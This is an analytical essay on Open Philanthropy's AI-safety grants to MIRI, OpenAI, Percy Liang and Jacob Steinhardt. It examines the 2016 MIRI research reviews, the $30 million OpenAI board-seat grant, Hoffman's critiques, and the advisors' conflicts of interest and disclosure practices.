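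The reviewer who found the faulty proof also asked why the authors had ignored a simple standard method that combines several experts' forecasts and gives more weight to experts with better records. Soares answered that the paper contained an example designed to make this method fail. In the example, a single toss of a fair coin settles a long run of predictions, and the forecaster learns the result only at the end. If the coin lands heads, an expert who always predicts heads is credited with a huge number of correct predictions from one lucky toss. The method then gives that expert far too much weight. Soares conceded that the proof had been "a bit lax", and Taylor posted clarifications. The reviewer had caught real gaps but had probably missed one of the paper's main points. Soares wrote these replies after Open Philanthropy had finished deciding on the grant, and its staff could not easily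 have settled such a point themselves.

### From the reviews to $500,000

After the reviews were done and Dewey had completed roughly 100 hours of study, the staff held their day-long meeting with the advisors. Open Philanthropy concluded that both groups of reviewers had found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", that the theorem-proving paper was a notable exception, and that opinions of Kosoy's draft were very mixed.

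Open Philanthropy also asked the advisors how much research the whole sample represented. It summarized their answer by saying that the total output was about what one might expect from an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student in one to three years, and that a supervised student would have produced substantially more. The comparison was unflattering for an organization that had spent $1.65 million in 2015, and it annoyed some of MIRI's supporters.

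The sample used for the comparison left out much of MIRI's work and, at Open Philanthropy's request, favoured recent hires. The published account is based on the staff's impression of their conversation with the advisors, written up by someone other than Beckstead. It is unknown whether all four advisors would have described the comparison in these words.

The advisors strongly agreed that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. They differed somewhat about its relevance in other scenarios, and Christiano tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the underlying problem better than the others did, and it listed his optimism among its reasons to doubt its own verdict. A sceptic could just as well attribute his optimism to his having worked with MIRI. Leaving his papers out of the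 sample did not help show which explanation was right.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. If it had wanted MIRI to grow as fast as possible, it would have given about $1.5 million a year, probably for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. Its staff thought someone could argue for any annual amount from zero to $1.5 million, and chose one that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". The amount was close to what they expected to give good academic groups, though not the very best.

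The reviews explain why Open Philanthropy did not give MIRI $1.5 million, but its reasons for giving $500,000 came mostly from elsewhere. Few people were qualified to assess the research, so Open Philanthropy could easily be wrong about it, and if it was, MIRI had little hope of money from traditional sources. The advisors and staff also broadly agreed that MIRI deserved something for having explained the value alignment problem (how to make an AI system pursue what people actually want) years before most others took it up. MIRI's senior staff had also spent a great deal of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy compared part of the grant to the "participation grants" that GiveWell paid charities for going through its evaluations.

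### Soares's forecasts

Before sending out the papers, Beckstead asked Soares to predict the reviews, because he thought this would help Open Philanthropy interpret them. He also invited Soares to say if the exercise looked like a waste of time and to propose something better. Both requests were good ideas, because an applicant who has predicted the reviews has less room to explain away a bad one, and asking for objections early makes them harder for a funder to ignore.

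Soares estimated how likely each paper was to get a bad, "meh" or good reception from external reviewers, and warned that he had not thought very hard about the numbers.

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two lukewarm reviews |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two unfavourable reviews |
| "Optimal Predictors" (draft) | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed, counting the advisors' reviews |
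| "Proof-Producing Reflection" | 25% | 65% | 10% | One very favourable review |

If each percentage is the chance for a single reviewer, Soares expected slightly more than one good review out of seven. The published reviews include one that is clearly good. So he was about right on the number of good reviews but wrong about which paper would get one, since he had given that paper a 10% chance. He had expected most readers not to understand the theorem-proving paper, and a few to dismiss it as an attempt at something Gödel had shown was impossible.

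Soares also wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result on delayed answers incorrect, but a reviewer then wrote that its validity "cannot be established". He was more accurate about the kinds of complaint he would hear. He had predicted that people would accuse the same paper of neglecting obvious simplifications from the study of online learning, and he later picked out a passage in the advisor's review as exactly what he had imagined.

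He forecast the advisors' views on progress and importance separately, and rightly expected them to be harder to persuade on importance. He gave a 15% chance that an advisor would think badly of "Inductive Coherence" as progress on MIRI's own terms, and a 45% chance that one would think badly of its importance for AI risk.

### How much an unimpressed reviewer should count

MIRI called the reviews "generally negative" and noted that they mostly matched Soares's low-confidence predictions. That is to his credit, but it shows only that he understood how the reviewers would judge the research, which may still have been weak.

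Open Philanthropy reported that MIRI had said in advance that the reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, had explained why in comments that Soares passed on. He expected the ideas that eventually made AI safe to have very simple cores, so a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would feel that anyone could have thought of them. He wrote that where MIRI's proofs looked difficult, this was a sign that its researchers were still confused.

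How much should a lukewarm review count if MIRI was broadly right? The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that a donor begins by thinking it 50% likely that MIRI has made strong progress. If it has, a reviewer will be lukewarm with probability 0.8, because the work is so hard to appreciate. If it has made little progress, the probability is 0.95. After one lukewarm review, the donor should calculate

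0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.46

and so move from 50% to about 46%. A second, independent review of the same kind takes the figure to about 41%, and seven of them take it to 23%.

So MIRI would have been right that any single review should hardly have moved anyone, but wrong about many reviews taken together. A donor would have learned nothing from the reviews only if the two probabilities were equal, and it is hard to believe that strong progress would make no difference to what experts think.

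The academics' reviews may not have been independent, because people trained in the same field may all dislike an unfamiliar style for the same reason. If so, the seventh lukewarm review adds little to the first. The advisors were even less independent. When asked whether the theorem-proving paper tackled a real obstacle, one of them answered partly by agreeing with an essay by Christiano. The advisor who reviewed the paper on delayed answers added several paragraphs after discussing it with other reviewers. The advisors could hardly have debated the work properly without influencing one another, but their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate judgments would be.

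On the same numbers, an enthusiastic review is far more informative than a lukewarm one. A reviewer would be enthusiastic with probability 0.2 if progress were strong and 0.05 if it were weak, so one enthusiastic review raises the donor's estimate of the chance that progress is strong from 50% to 80%. It would take about eight lukewarm reviews to bring that estimate back to 50%.

Soares's forecasts suggest which papers were worth sending out. He gave the paper on delayed answers an 8% chance of a good review. If that forecast assumed strong progress, and the chance was 5% without it, then a lukewarm review would lower a donor's estimate that there had been strong progress only from 50% to 49%. He gave the "grain of truth" paper a 40% chance, so on the same assumptions a lukewarm review would have moved the donor to 39% and a good one to 89%. This exaggerates the difference somewhat, because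 a technically strong paper might please academics even if it contributed nothing to safety. Still, it seems Open Philanthropy could have learned a lot from the "grain of truth" paper, which it didn't send out, and very little from the one it did.

Soares later described this as an honest miscommunication. He had meant that these particular papers were weak evidence of MIRI's technical ability, no matter who reviewed them. He believed Open Philanthropy's staff thought he doubted the external reviewers, and so felt free to rely on the advisors' opinions of the same papers.

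The reviewers also gave reasons for their verdicts, which the calculation ignores. An algorithm that needs double-exponential time is slow whether or not its critic understands MIRI's philosophy. Soares accepted many of the criticisms, including nearly everything in the harsher review of the paper on delayed answers. He maintained that the papers mattered mainly for what they led to, and MIRI argued that the two Garrabrant papers had led directly to logical induction.

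### An advisor's reply to the critics

In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, Cotton-Barratt (2016) explained why he was giving to MIRI for the first time although he did not fully endorse its approach. In the public discussion of the post, one reader complained that Open Philanthropy had measured fundamental research by counting papers. An Open Philanthropy advisor who had helped review the research replied that this was "definitely not our process".

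Cotton-Barratt took part of the blame, since his own essay had mentioned papers written as a measure. But the comparison with a graduate student had struck him as unfair. If he told a bright student to work on AI safety, left the student alone for one to three years and got back what MIRI had produced, he would be ecstatic. He suspected that the reviewers had graded the difficulty of the theorems, when MIRI's real contribution was finding the right way to state the problems.

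The advisor answered that they cared a lot about building theory, and that at least some of the other reviewers did too. As evidence, they cited the external reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" who had asked why anyone should want the particular properties the paper defined. That objection was to the theory itself, so a cleverer proof would not have answered it. The advisor added that nobody can judge a definition without seeing what can be proved from it.

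The published reviews support the advisor on this. The external reviewers did comment on difficulty, as Open Philanthropy had asked, but their longest objections were to how MIRI had set up its problems. Cotton-Barratt agreed that the reviewers had paid significant attention to theory, but he still had a smaller disagreement. He was inclined to give MIRI the benefit of the doubt when it could not clearly explain why its work was valuable, and he thought Open Philanthropy was not.

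### The 2017 renewal

Open Philanthropy had expected to reassess MIRI in depth after two years. But in October 2017, after little more than a year, it committed $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. This was $250,000 less than the annual sum it had declined to give in 2016. MIRI (2017) described the grant as by far the largest contribution it had received to date.

The advisors had not changed their minds, and Open Philanthropy wrote that the balance of their opinions and arguments still left it sceptical of the value of MIRI's research. The main change was a very positive review of the logical induction work from one machine learning researcher, whose standing a close advisor had vouched for. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with similar credentials who was as excited. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quotes this passage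 and credits the logical induction paper with the improved opinion of MIRI's technical work.

One enthusiastic reviewer could conceivably justify so much money, since a single glowing review outweighs several lukewarm ones on the illustrative numbers above. But that arithmetic assumes that the donor chose the reviewer without knowing what they would say. A donor who keeps asking will eventually find an enthusiast, and Open Philanthropy did not say how many people it had asked. Suppose that a donor approaches ten people and learns only whether at least one was enthusiastic. The chance that at least one was is 89% if progress was strong and 40% if it was weak. Learning that someone was enthusiastic should therefore raise the donor's estimate of the chance that progress was strong from 50% to about 69%, compared with 80% if the donor had chosen a single reviewer in advance and that reviewer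 was enthusiastic.

The 2017 reviewer had better evidence than the academics in 2016. The academics had read two preliminary papers that Soares himself did not find particularly compelling on their own, whereas the 2017 reviewer assessed the result those papers led to, which Open Philanthropy had said in 2016 it wanted to see written up. After the review, Open Philanthropy's staff thought the case for a "nontrivial chance" that MIRI's research would prove extremely valuable was much more robust. This is a modest claim, compatible with the advisors being right about the most likely outcome. The staff said they would not generally make a comparable grant on the strength of one such review alone, but this one counted for more because they already valued MIRI's distinctive perspective and its long history of work on the problem.

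Part of the increase was unrelated to new evidence about the research. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had worried that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, because it had made few others in the field. By late 2017 it had made several more, and the worry had faded. It now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It added $2,652,500 over two years in 2019 and $7,703,750 in 2020. Open Philanthropy said a committee had set the 2019 amount by combining its members' judgements.

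In 2016, anyone could find out who the advisors were, learn that Christiano had worked with MIRI, and read five of the external reviews. For the much larger grant, Open Philanthropy described the decisive reviewer's credentials but named neither the reviewer nor the advisor who had vouched for them, so outsiders could not check whether either had a connection with MIRI.

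## Grants to the advisors' employers, supervisors and own projects

In March 2017, seven months before it renewed MIRI's funding, Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, sixty times what it had given MIRI the year before. OpenAI employed two of the four advisors who had judged MIRI's papers. Open Philanthropy was more open about this grant than about the MIRI renewal, naming both men and describing their ties to Karnofsky. It wrote far less about what it had done to keep those ties from affecting the decision.

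### What the $30 million was for

Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI rather than from what the money would pay for. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week for all-hands and other meetings. He would argue for alignment research, as long as there was promising work to do, and for close study of the policy problems AI might cause. He would also push for good basic research.

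Open Philanthropy thought that labs like OpenAI would probably be essential places for safety research, especially if industry pulled ahead of universities. It expected that a respected lab that took the risks seriously would give the subject more credibility elsewhere, and that people would listen to the lab on policy if transformative AI seemed close. The staff also hoped to learn about the field and get to know its top researchers.

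They expected the size of the grant to surprise people, and wrote that it would be "prohibitively difficult" to communicate their full thinking. They explained in part that work on AI risk would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on safety. They also found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, so they preferred to be in a position to respond to events rather than bet on any one line of research.

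These are decent reasons to want to be close to OpenAI, but they don't explain why the grant was $30 million. A board seat and a weekly visit would have been just as useful for $5 million, if OpenAI had agreed to that. Open Philanthropy did not say how it chose the amount, although for MIRI's far smaller grant it had published the range its staff considered and why they settled on the final figure.

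Open Philanthropy liked OpenAI partly because the two shared values, and it no longer knew of any clear disagreement between them. This also created some tension in the argument, because a director who agrees with the management changes little. Open Philanthropy answered that the two had started from different assumptions and might well disagree later. At its launch, OpenAI had stressed spreading AI widely, whereas Open Philanthropy thought that some breakthroughs might have to stay secure to prevent accidents or misuse.

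### What the disclosure left out

The 31-word disclosure at the end of the announcement covers the two advisors' jobs at OpenAI, the house they shared with Karnofsky, and his engagement to Amodei's sister. Earlier in the announcement, Open Philanthropy mentioned "informal relationships" between its people and OpenAI's, without naming anyone, as one reason to expect good communication. The announcement thus presents the same ties as both an advantage and a conflict of interest. Both descriptions are fair, since a friend inside a lab can tell a funder what is really going on there, but the friendship may also make the funder slow to think badly of the lab.

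Open Philanthropy did not name the grant investigator, although it had named Beckstead for the MIRI grant and would name Dewey for a Stanford grant two months later. It mentioned no recusals. It also did not say whether Amodei and Christiano had stayed out of the discussions, or whether the advisors it consulted included Olah and Steinhardt, for whom it listed no ties to OpenAI.

It also did not say who had approved the grant. Karnofsky and Tuna normally gave final approval, and Karnofsky said at an event that June that he usually ended up approving what staff proposed (GiveWell, 2017). If they handled the OpenAI grant the same way, Karnofsky helped approve a grant that put him on OpenAI's board while he lived with two of its researchers. At the same event, he called both himself and Tuna, the only other known approver, non-experts.

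Karnofsky could hardly have recused himself fully, because OpenAI and Open Philanthropy were mainly arranging his own role. But negotiating the partnership, judging whether it was worth $30 million and sitting on the board were separate jobs, and he didn't have to do all three. Tuna could have made the decision alone after hearing from him, and a colleague with no friends at OpenAI could have written the case against the grant. Open Philanthropy may have done something like this, but it didn't report it.

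For its $500,000 grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy had commissioned outside reviews and made some allowance for Christiano's ties. For this grant, which was sixty times as large, it reported no external reviewers and no adjustment for anyone's ties. Part of the difference is reasonable, because this time it was not paying for a body of research that professors could assess. But it could still have asked someone who had served on the boards of a few research organisations whether one seat was likely to carry much influence.

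OpenAI's staff reviewed the announcement before publication. This was routine, so it does little to suggest that the grantee controlled what the public learned. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), about a grant of $1,995,425 in the same month, carries the same notice.

### Hoffman's objections

The best-known criticism came within weeks from Ben Hoffman, a blogger who had once worked for GiveWell. His main argument was about track records. In *Effective Altruism is self-recommending*, he wrote that GiveWell began by choosing among existing charities, which only required it to know better than other donors, and that Open Philanthropy then started helping to design programmes, which takes the kind of judgement a charity's founder needs. By buying a board seat, he argued, Open Philanthropy was claiming to know better than the people who ran OpenAI, before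 it had any particular programme in mind.

Each move required more trust from donors. Hoffman thought Open Philanthropy was earning that trust in the wrong way, because the trust rested on the money and attention that earlier promises had attracted. As far as he knew, nobody had checked whether the benefits GiveWell predicted had appeared. He wanted to see results before Open Philanthropy took on more responsibility.

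Hoffman also asked why Karnofsky should be the one to sit on the board. Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, had written about the dangers of AI and had asked a former head of MIRI for comments on a draft. If OpenAI needed a stronger advocate for safety, Open Philanthropy could have paid for a seat for Bostrom, Yudkowsky or Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist. Hoffman granted that Karnofsky had engaged with the arguments for longer and in more depth than OpenAI's founders.

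Hoffman raised the personal ties last. He found it worrying that Open Philanthropy's largest grant outside GiveWell's top charities went to the employer of Karnofsky's "housemate and future brother-in-law". But he wrote that nepotism was not his central objection. The ties would not have bothered him if the grant had obviously been a good idea, he wrote, since people with shared values often become close. They bothered him because he saw no clear and specific case for the grant.

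It is reasonable to give a conflict of interest more weight when outsiders cannot check the reasons for a decision. If a school board hires a member's brother to replace a roof, she has more to explain when his was the only bid and nobody can say what the price covers than when his was the lowest of ten bids for the same work. Open Philanthropy had admitted that it could not communicate its full reasoning, so outsiders had to rely on its judgement, which its advisors' ties to grantees put in question.

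Hoffman's companion post, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, looks weaker in hindsight. He thought it more likely than not that OpenAI and DeepMind were largely working on problems with little relevance to superintelligence. If so, the grant would draw attention and money away from groups that worked on the danger directly, such as MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. OpenAI became one of the leading developers of advanced AI, as Open Philanthropy had guessed it might. Open Philanthropy also sharply increased its support for MIRI that October, so MIRI did not lose its funding, at least not soon.

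### Whether $30 million was a lot of money

Some people thought Open Philanthropy had got a bargain, because $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion in commitments that OpenAI's founders and their allies had announced. Hoffman (2017), however, argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. A donor who came to the subject a year later would see OpenAI listed among Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants and conclude that it was a safety organisation.

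Several readers disagreed in the comments. One, who writes as Aceso Under Glass, suggested that OpenAI might have been willing to give the seat away, but charged for it so that it could more easily refuse other groups. Perhaps no other organisation could have absorbed $30 million. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI's billion dollars had only been pledged, so the grant might be a large share of what it could spend. Hoffman replied that this would make things worse, because Open Philanthropy would then be substantially enlarging an organisation that he believed was adding to the danger. He also noted that most of the friendly explanations required Open Philanthropy to have misled the public about its reasons.

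Later litigation between Musk and OpenAI has settled the factual question. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024) reports OpenAI's account that the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. OpenAI had an interest in making Musk's share look small, but his own figure is lower. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he testified to giving roughly $38 million, although he was OpenAI's biggest backer in 2017.

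So Open Philanthropy's grant was nearly four fifths as large as Musk's total donations, and more than a fifth of the roughly $135 million that the nonprofit raised. Hoffman was wrong to treat it as a token sum, so his inference that OpenAI must mainly have wanted an endorsement doesn't hold, although OpenAI may well have valued one. But the grant's size makes his reply to the commenter more important, because that much money could have helped OpenAI build more powerful systems sooner.

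It is hard to say how much the grant helped. In a public discussion titled *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, someone who had looked at messages from the time and debriefed Karnofsky thought that, without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money earlier and brought forward its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its for-profit company. On this view, the grant kept OpenAI a pure nonprofit for somewhat longer. The same person thought there was effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to get started without the grant, which is surely right, because OpenAI was founded more than a year before the grant.

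Another participant in that discussion compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to bring in large investors. The comparison can be worked through with the figures above. With about $105 million from everyone else, OpenAI's chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.99^105 ≈ 65%

and a further $30 million would raise it to about 74%. Nine percentage points would be a lot for one grant to contribute, but the 1% is invented, and real experiments build on each other in a way that draws from an urn do not. A participant who had served on the board of Vicarious, one of the companies Open Philanthropy had considered in 2017, rejected the comparison. Labs like Vicarious had raised money on a good story and smaller milestones, and OpenAI could in theory have called on the rest of its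 founders' billion. Given how little of that billion Musk ever paid, it would have been risky to count on it.

### How well the defence holds up

Karnofsky answered some of these criticisms at the June 2017 event, when an audience member asked whether OpenAI might contribute to a bad outcome. He called the grant a "big risky swing". He said that many of the best researchers were in industry and that OpenAI was a leading lab a philanthropist could fund. The grant was meant more to help shape OpenAI, he said, than to speed it up as it was.

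He also disagreed that safety research was in a race with research that makes AI more powerful. He expected safety research to become easier as powerful systems came closer, and doubted the value of ten years of pure safety work done before any progress in capabilities. If he was right, some acceleration was acceptable in exchange for influence over a leading lab, but it was much more harmful if safety research has to be finished before the systems arrive. This disagreement had little to do with who lived together, and people with no tie to OpenAI took both sides of it.

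GiveWell's transcript shows that Open Philanthropy talked extensively with the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and others whom Karnofsky considered the most knowledgeable and the most worried, and that it laid out the pros and cons with them. This is better evidence of outside consultation than anything in the announcement. Both organisations depended on Open Philanthropy for money, so they had a reason to be polite about its plans, but they also had a reason to object because they stood to lose if it spent its budget elsewhere. Karnofsky did not report what they had advised, and he added that consulting them did not make the decision automatically right. The consultation makes it unlikely that he relied only on advisors who worked at OpenAI, but it is weak evidence that the grant was a good one.

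In the same talk, he described a problem that consultation would not solve. Asked how he would measure progress in AI safety, he said that Open Philanthropy could count the people in the field and then ask "our technical advisors, the people we trust most" how good those people and their research were. His example of valuable research was a recent OpenAI paper with his technical advisors among the main authors. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the one that looked more like a backflip, and the robot gradually learned to do one, although nobody had written a formula for a good backflip.

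It was a good example, and developers later used the same basic method to train chatbots. But advisors who help measure a field's progress are judging their own work when they and their employer produce some of its leading research. Open Philanthropy planned to ask, when it considered renewing the OpenAI grant, whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing risk. Amodei and Christiano would have been among the people best informed to answer, but working for OpenAI would have made it especially hard for them to say no.

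Open Philanthropy stated its ties openly, which counts in its favour. Hoffman could discuss the relationship because he could read about it in the announcement, and most foundations would not have told the public who their director lived with. Disclosure lets other people allow for a bias but does not remove it, and they need to see the reasoning to judge where the bias might have entered. The announcement specified who knew whom but included very little about how Open Philanthropy had settled on the grant's size or who had argued against it.

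The argument that the field was small is stronger for some questions than for others. Even Aceso Under Glass began by disclosing a friendship with the person who was the strongest link between OpenAI and Open Philanthropy, so it was probably impossible to find a well-informed judge of OpenAI's safety research with no connection to anyone involved. But plenty of lawyers and experienced directors could have answered the governance question of whether a minority seat on a nonprofit's board would give Karnofsky real influence. The field's size also doesn't justify leaving out whether the two advisors with no listed tie to OpenAI had a say.

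### What became of the seat

The case for the grant depended on influence, and there is little public evidence of how much Karnofsky had. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, the person who had debriefed him gave only a general account, in which Karnofsky kept safety and governance on the agenda and pressed OpenAI's other leaders to consider them. That person also conceded that it is hard to establish what any one director changed. Open Philanthropy had promised informal reviews each year and a deeper one after three years. Whether the partnership had made a concrete difference was to be one of the main questions, but Open Philanthropy did not add any answers to the grant page.

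According to the same discussion, Altman's attitude in the negotiations was roughly that he would love to have Open Philanthropy involved but would not mind if it declined. If that is accurate, OpenAI might have accepted a smaller donation for the same seat. That account also fits poorly with Hoffman's suspicion that OpenAI badly wanted the endorsement.

Karnofsky treated the board seat as temporary. In *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the grant was partly a way to help with OpenAI's governance for a few years at a crucial early time. He left the board, citing a potential conflict of interest, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife and a former OpenAI employee, had helped to launch a rival lab, Anthropic. He had joined in 2017 despite a family tie to one of OpenAI's researchers. Company directors commonly accept a family tie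 to an employee but not to a competitor, because a competitor's interests are openly opposed to the company's. But a relative on the payroll can also make it harder for a director to criticise the management, which was Karnofsky's job on the board.

The seat later went to Helen Toner, according to *Open Phil*, a collection of passages from the blog Astral Codex Ten. Toner had once managed Open Philanthropy's grantmaking process. The seat gave her some power, and in November 2023 she was one of the directors who dismissed Altman as chief executive. But the company's employees and investors took his side. He returned within days, and Toner lost the seat, six years after the grant.

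OpenAI created a profit-making subsidiary in 2019 and became a public benefit corporation in 2025, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The original nonprofit kept a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion by March 2026, and plans to give away at least $1 billion in 2026. Once a grantee, it is now a far richer grantmaker than its funder, Coefficient Giving, and has hired one of Coefficient Giving's former managing directors to run its work on health.

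Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, where Dario and Daniela Amodei are top executives. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* cites a Forbes estimate that each co-founder owns roughly 1.8% of the company. Each stake would be worth almost $7 billion at Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. All the co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Transformer discloses in the same article that its main funder is Coefficient Giving. *Holden Karnofsky*, a biography published by the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, states that he has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife.

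The decision should not be judged by these fortunes, which nobody involved could have expected. In March 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shares to give anyone, and Anthropic did not exist. The conflict of interest at the time involved friends' jobs and reputations, a future brother-in-law's employer and a prominent post for Karnofsky himself. These interests were enough to call for a safeguard.

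### Percy Liang at Stanford

Two months after the OpenAI announcement, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,337,600 over four years for Percy Liang, a professor at Stanford. The grant was to support about three graduate students and roughly a fifth of Liang's research time. He planned to work on defending machine learning systems against inputs designed to fool them, and on enabling systems to detect gaps in their knowledge. He was also interested in verifying that software does what its designers intended, and in giving a system its goals in something like ordinary English.

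Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford in 2016, and Liang appears to have been his supervisor. Doctoral students depend on their supervisors for references and often for research funding, so Steinhardt would find it hard to recommend rejecting Liang's proposal. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017) reports that two technical advisors reviewed the proposal, felt largely positive about it and recommended the grant to Dewey, the investigator. It doesn't name the advisors or any of the graduate students.

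If the pool was still the four advisors of 2016 and Dewey had picked two at random, Steinhardt would have had a 50% chance of being chosen. In practice, Dewey would have had a good reason to ask him, since some of these topics were close to Steinhardt's research, and an equally good reason not to. The version of the page online in 2025 has no relationship disclosure, but Open Philanthropy may have published one and later removed it, as it did on some of its other grant pages.

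The case for the grant hardly depends on Steinhardt. At the June event, Karnofsky described a chicken-and-egg problem in which young researchers avoid a subject when they see no senior people working on it, and senior people already have their own interests. Open Philanthropy had decided to fund whatever senior researchers it could. The applicant, a Stanford professor of machine learning who cared about the risks, was the kind of person it was looking for, and it had already given him $25,000 to free up time for the application.

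Open Philanthropy was also candid about its doubts. Its staff disagreed with Liang about which problems mattered most, and the two advisors disagreed with him and with each other about parts of the proposal. Liang had once changed Dewey's mind about a line of research that Dewey had doubted. Open Philanthropy chose to leave the agenda open and keep debating it, with in-depth updates about every six months. A funder doing a quiet favour for an advisor's supervisor would have had little reason to publish all this. The weak point was that renewal would depend partly on the technical advisors' evaluation of Liang's work. If Steinhardt was still an advisor in 2021, the same question about his role would have come up again.

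### Steinhardt's own group

By the end of 2019 Steinhardt was a professor at Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy recommended $1,111,000 over three years for research he would lead. This tie is more direct than Liang's because the person receiving the money had himself advised the funder. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* reproduces the announcement, which lists Dewey as the investigator and includes a note that Berkeley staff reviewed the page. Steinhardt would pay students to work on robustness (keeping a system reliable in unfamiliar or hostile conditions), on learning what people value, and on combining the preferences of different people.

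The text does not say that Steinhardt had been a technical advisor, whether he still was, or who judged the proposal. Presumably Steinhardt did not review his own application, but few of the others involved would have been strangers to him. Dewey had consulted him during the MIRI review. The other three advisors of 2016 had written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with him, so if Dewey turned to the usual people, he would have been asking Steinhardt's co-authors.

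The defence that the field was too small to supply independent reviewers is weakest here. Hardly anyone could review MIRI's mathematics in 2016, but by 2019 robustness was a mainstream topic in machine learning, and hundreds of academics could have assessed a proposal on it. Open Philanthropy had commissioned such reviews three years earlier, and may have done so again without mentioning it.

None of this makes the grant a poor choice. Steinhardt had co-written one of the best-known papers in AI safety, and few professors of machine learning at leading universities had made the subject a priority. The qualities that made him worth consulting in 2016 would have made him an attractive applicant to any funder in the field, even one that had never met him. Outsiders can therefore infer almost nothing from his advisory role about whether Open Philanthropy favoured him. A review by a named person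 outside the organisation would have given them much better evidence.

A further grant of $100,000 paid for operational support for his Berkeley lab. Open Philanthropy described it in two sentences that did not name an investigator, explain the decision or include a disclosure. The public explanations therefore became shorter as the ties became more direct, from a long essay about OpenAI to a couple of lines about an advisor's own lab. The most likely reason is that Open Philanthropy had stopped writing in detail about every grant by March 2017, it singled out OpenAI because of that grant's size and unusual structure, and $100,000 was a small sum by its standards. But tying the length of an explanation to the size of the grant will leave out small grants to close associates, for which a one-sentence disclosure would be easiest.

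The table lists these grants with the 2016 grant to MIRI, the only one of the five for which Open Philanthropy described a safeguard designed to address a particular advisor's tie.

| Grant | Tie | Disclosed on the grant page? | Known safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, $500,000 (2016) | Christiano had collaborated with MIRI | Yes | His collaborations left out of the sample; eight external reviewers |
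| OpenAI, $30 million (2017) | Employed Amodei and Christiano, who lived with Karnofsky; Karnofsky engaged to Amodei's sister and joining the board | Yes, except for who took part in the decision | Talks with MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and other labs; no recusal mentioned |
| Percy Liang, Stanford, $1,337,600 (2017) | Apparently Steinhardt's doctoral supervisor | Not in the 2025 version | Review by two unnamed advisors; Dewey investigated |
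| Steinhardt's research at Berkeley, $1,111,000 (2019) | Recipient had been a technical advisor | Not in the text that Longterm Wiki reproduces | Dewey investigated; no outside review mentioned |
| Steinhardt's Berkeley lab, $100,000 (undated) | Recipient had been a technical advisor | No | None mentioned |

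## How public disclosure ended in 2017 and what replaced it

Open Philanthropy stopped publishing relationship disclosures by default in August 2017. It also removed most of the old ones from its website. Staff still had to report their ties to grantees, but only to colleagues. By the time Steinhardt received his 2019 grant at Berkeley, it was normal for a grant page to have no disclosure.

### What the early disclosures contained

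Open Philanthropy probably took the practice of public disclosure from GiveWell, which since December 2013 has published a list of ties between its own people and the groups it funds. Some entries in GiveWell's *Relationship Disclosures* (2013) are very detailed. In one, GiveWell disclosed that Karnofsky had moved into a shared house in January 2013 with a man who had earlier introduced him by email to a co-founder of GiveDirectly, a cash-transfer charity, and that the co-founder had stayed there several times. GiveWell added that the housemate, who later joined the staff, did not evaluate the charity, and that it had made GiveDirectly a top charity in November 2012, so readers could see that the recommendation came before the move.

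Open Philanthropy published its disclosures on the pages for individual grants. A long disclosure about the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants round survives in a copy on GiveWell's website. Open Philanthropy began it by warning that its staff overlapped with the effective altruism community, where many people know each other socially or through work, and then listed specific ties. Dewey, who was helping to run the round, was a friend and former coworker of Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decisions about the grant. Beckstead was also a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and applicants had submitted two proposals on its behalf. MIRI's executive director lived with two GiveWell analysts. One applicant was a longtime donor to GiveWell, and staff had lesser social ties to other applicants, whom Open Philanthropy did not list.

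A reader can learn from this who knew whom, but not whether Beckstead argued for any of his friends' proposals or whether anyone recused themselves. Open Philanthropy omitted the same kind of information from its two sentences about OpenAI. It wrote less about the tie to MIRI but handled it better, mentioning Christiano's collaborations with MIRI where it explained how staff had chosen the papers, so readers learned about the tie and the precaution together.

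### The change of August 2017

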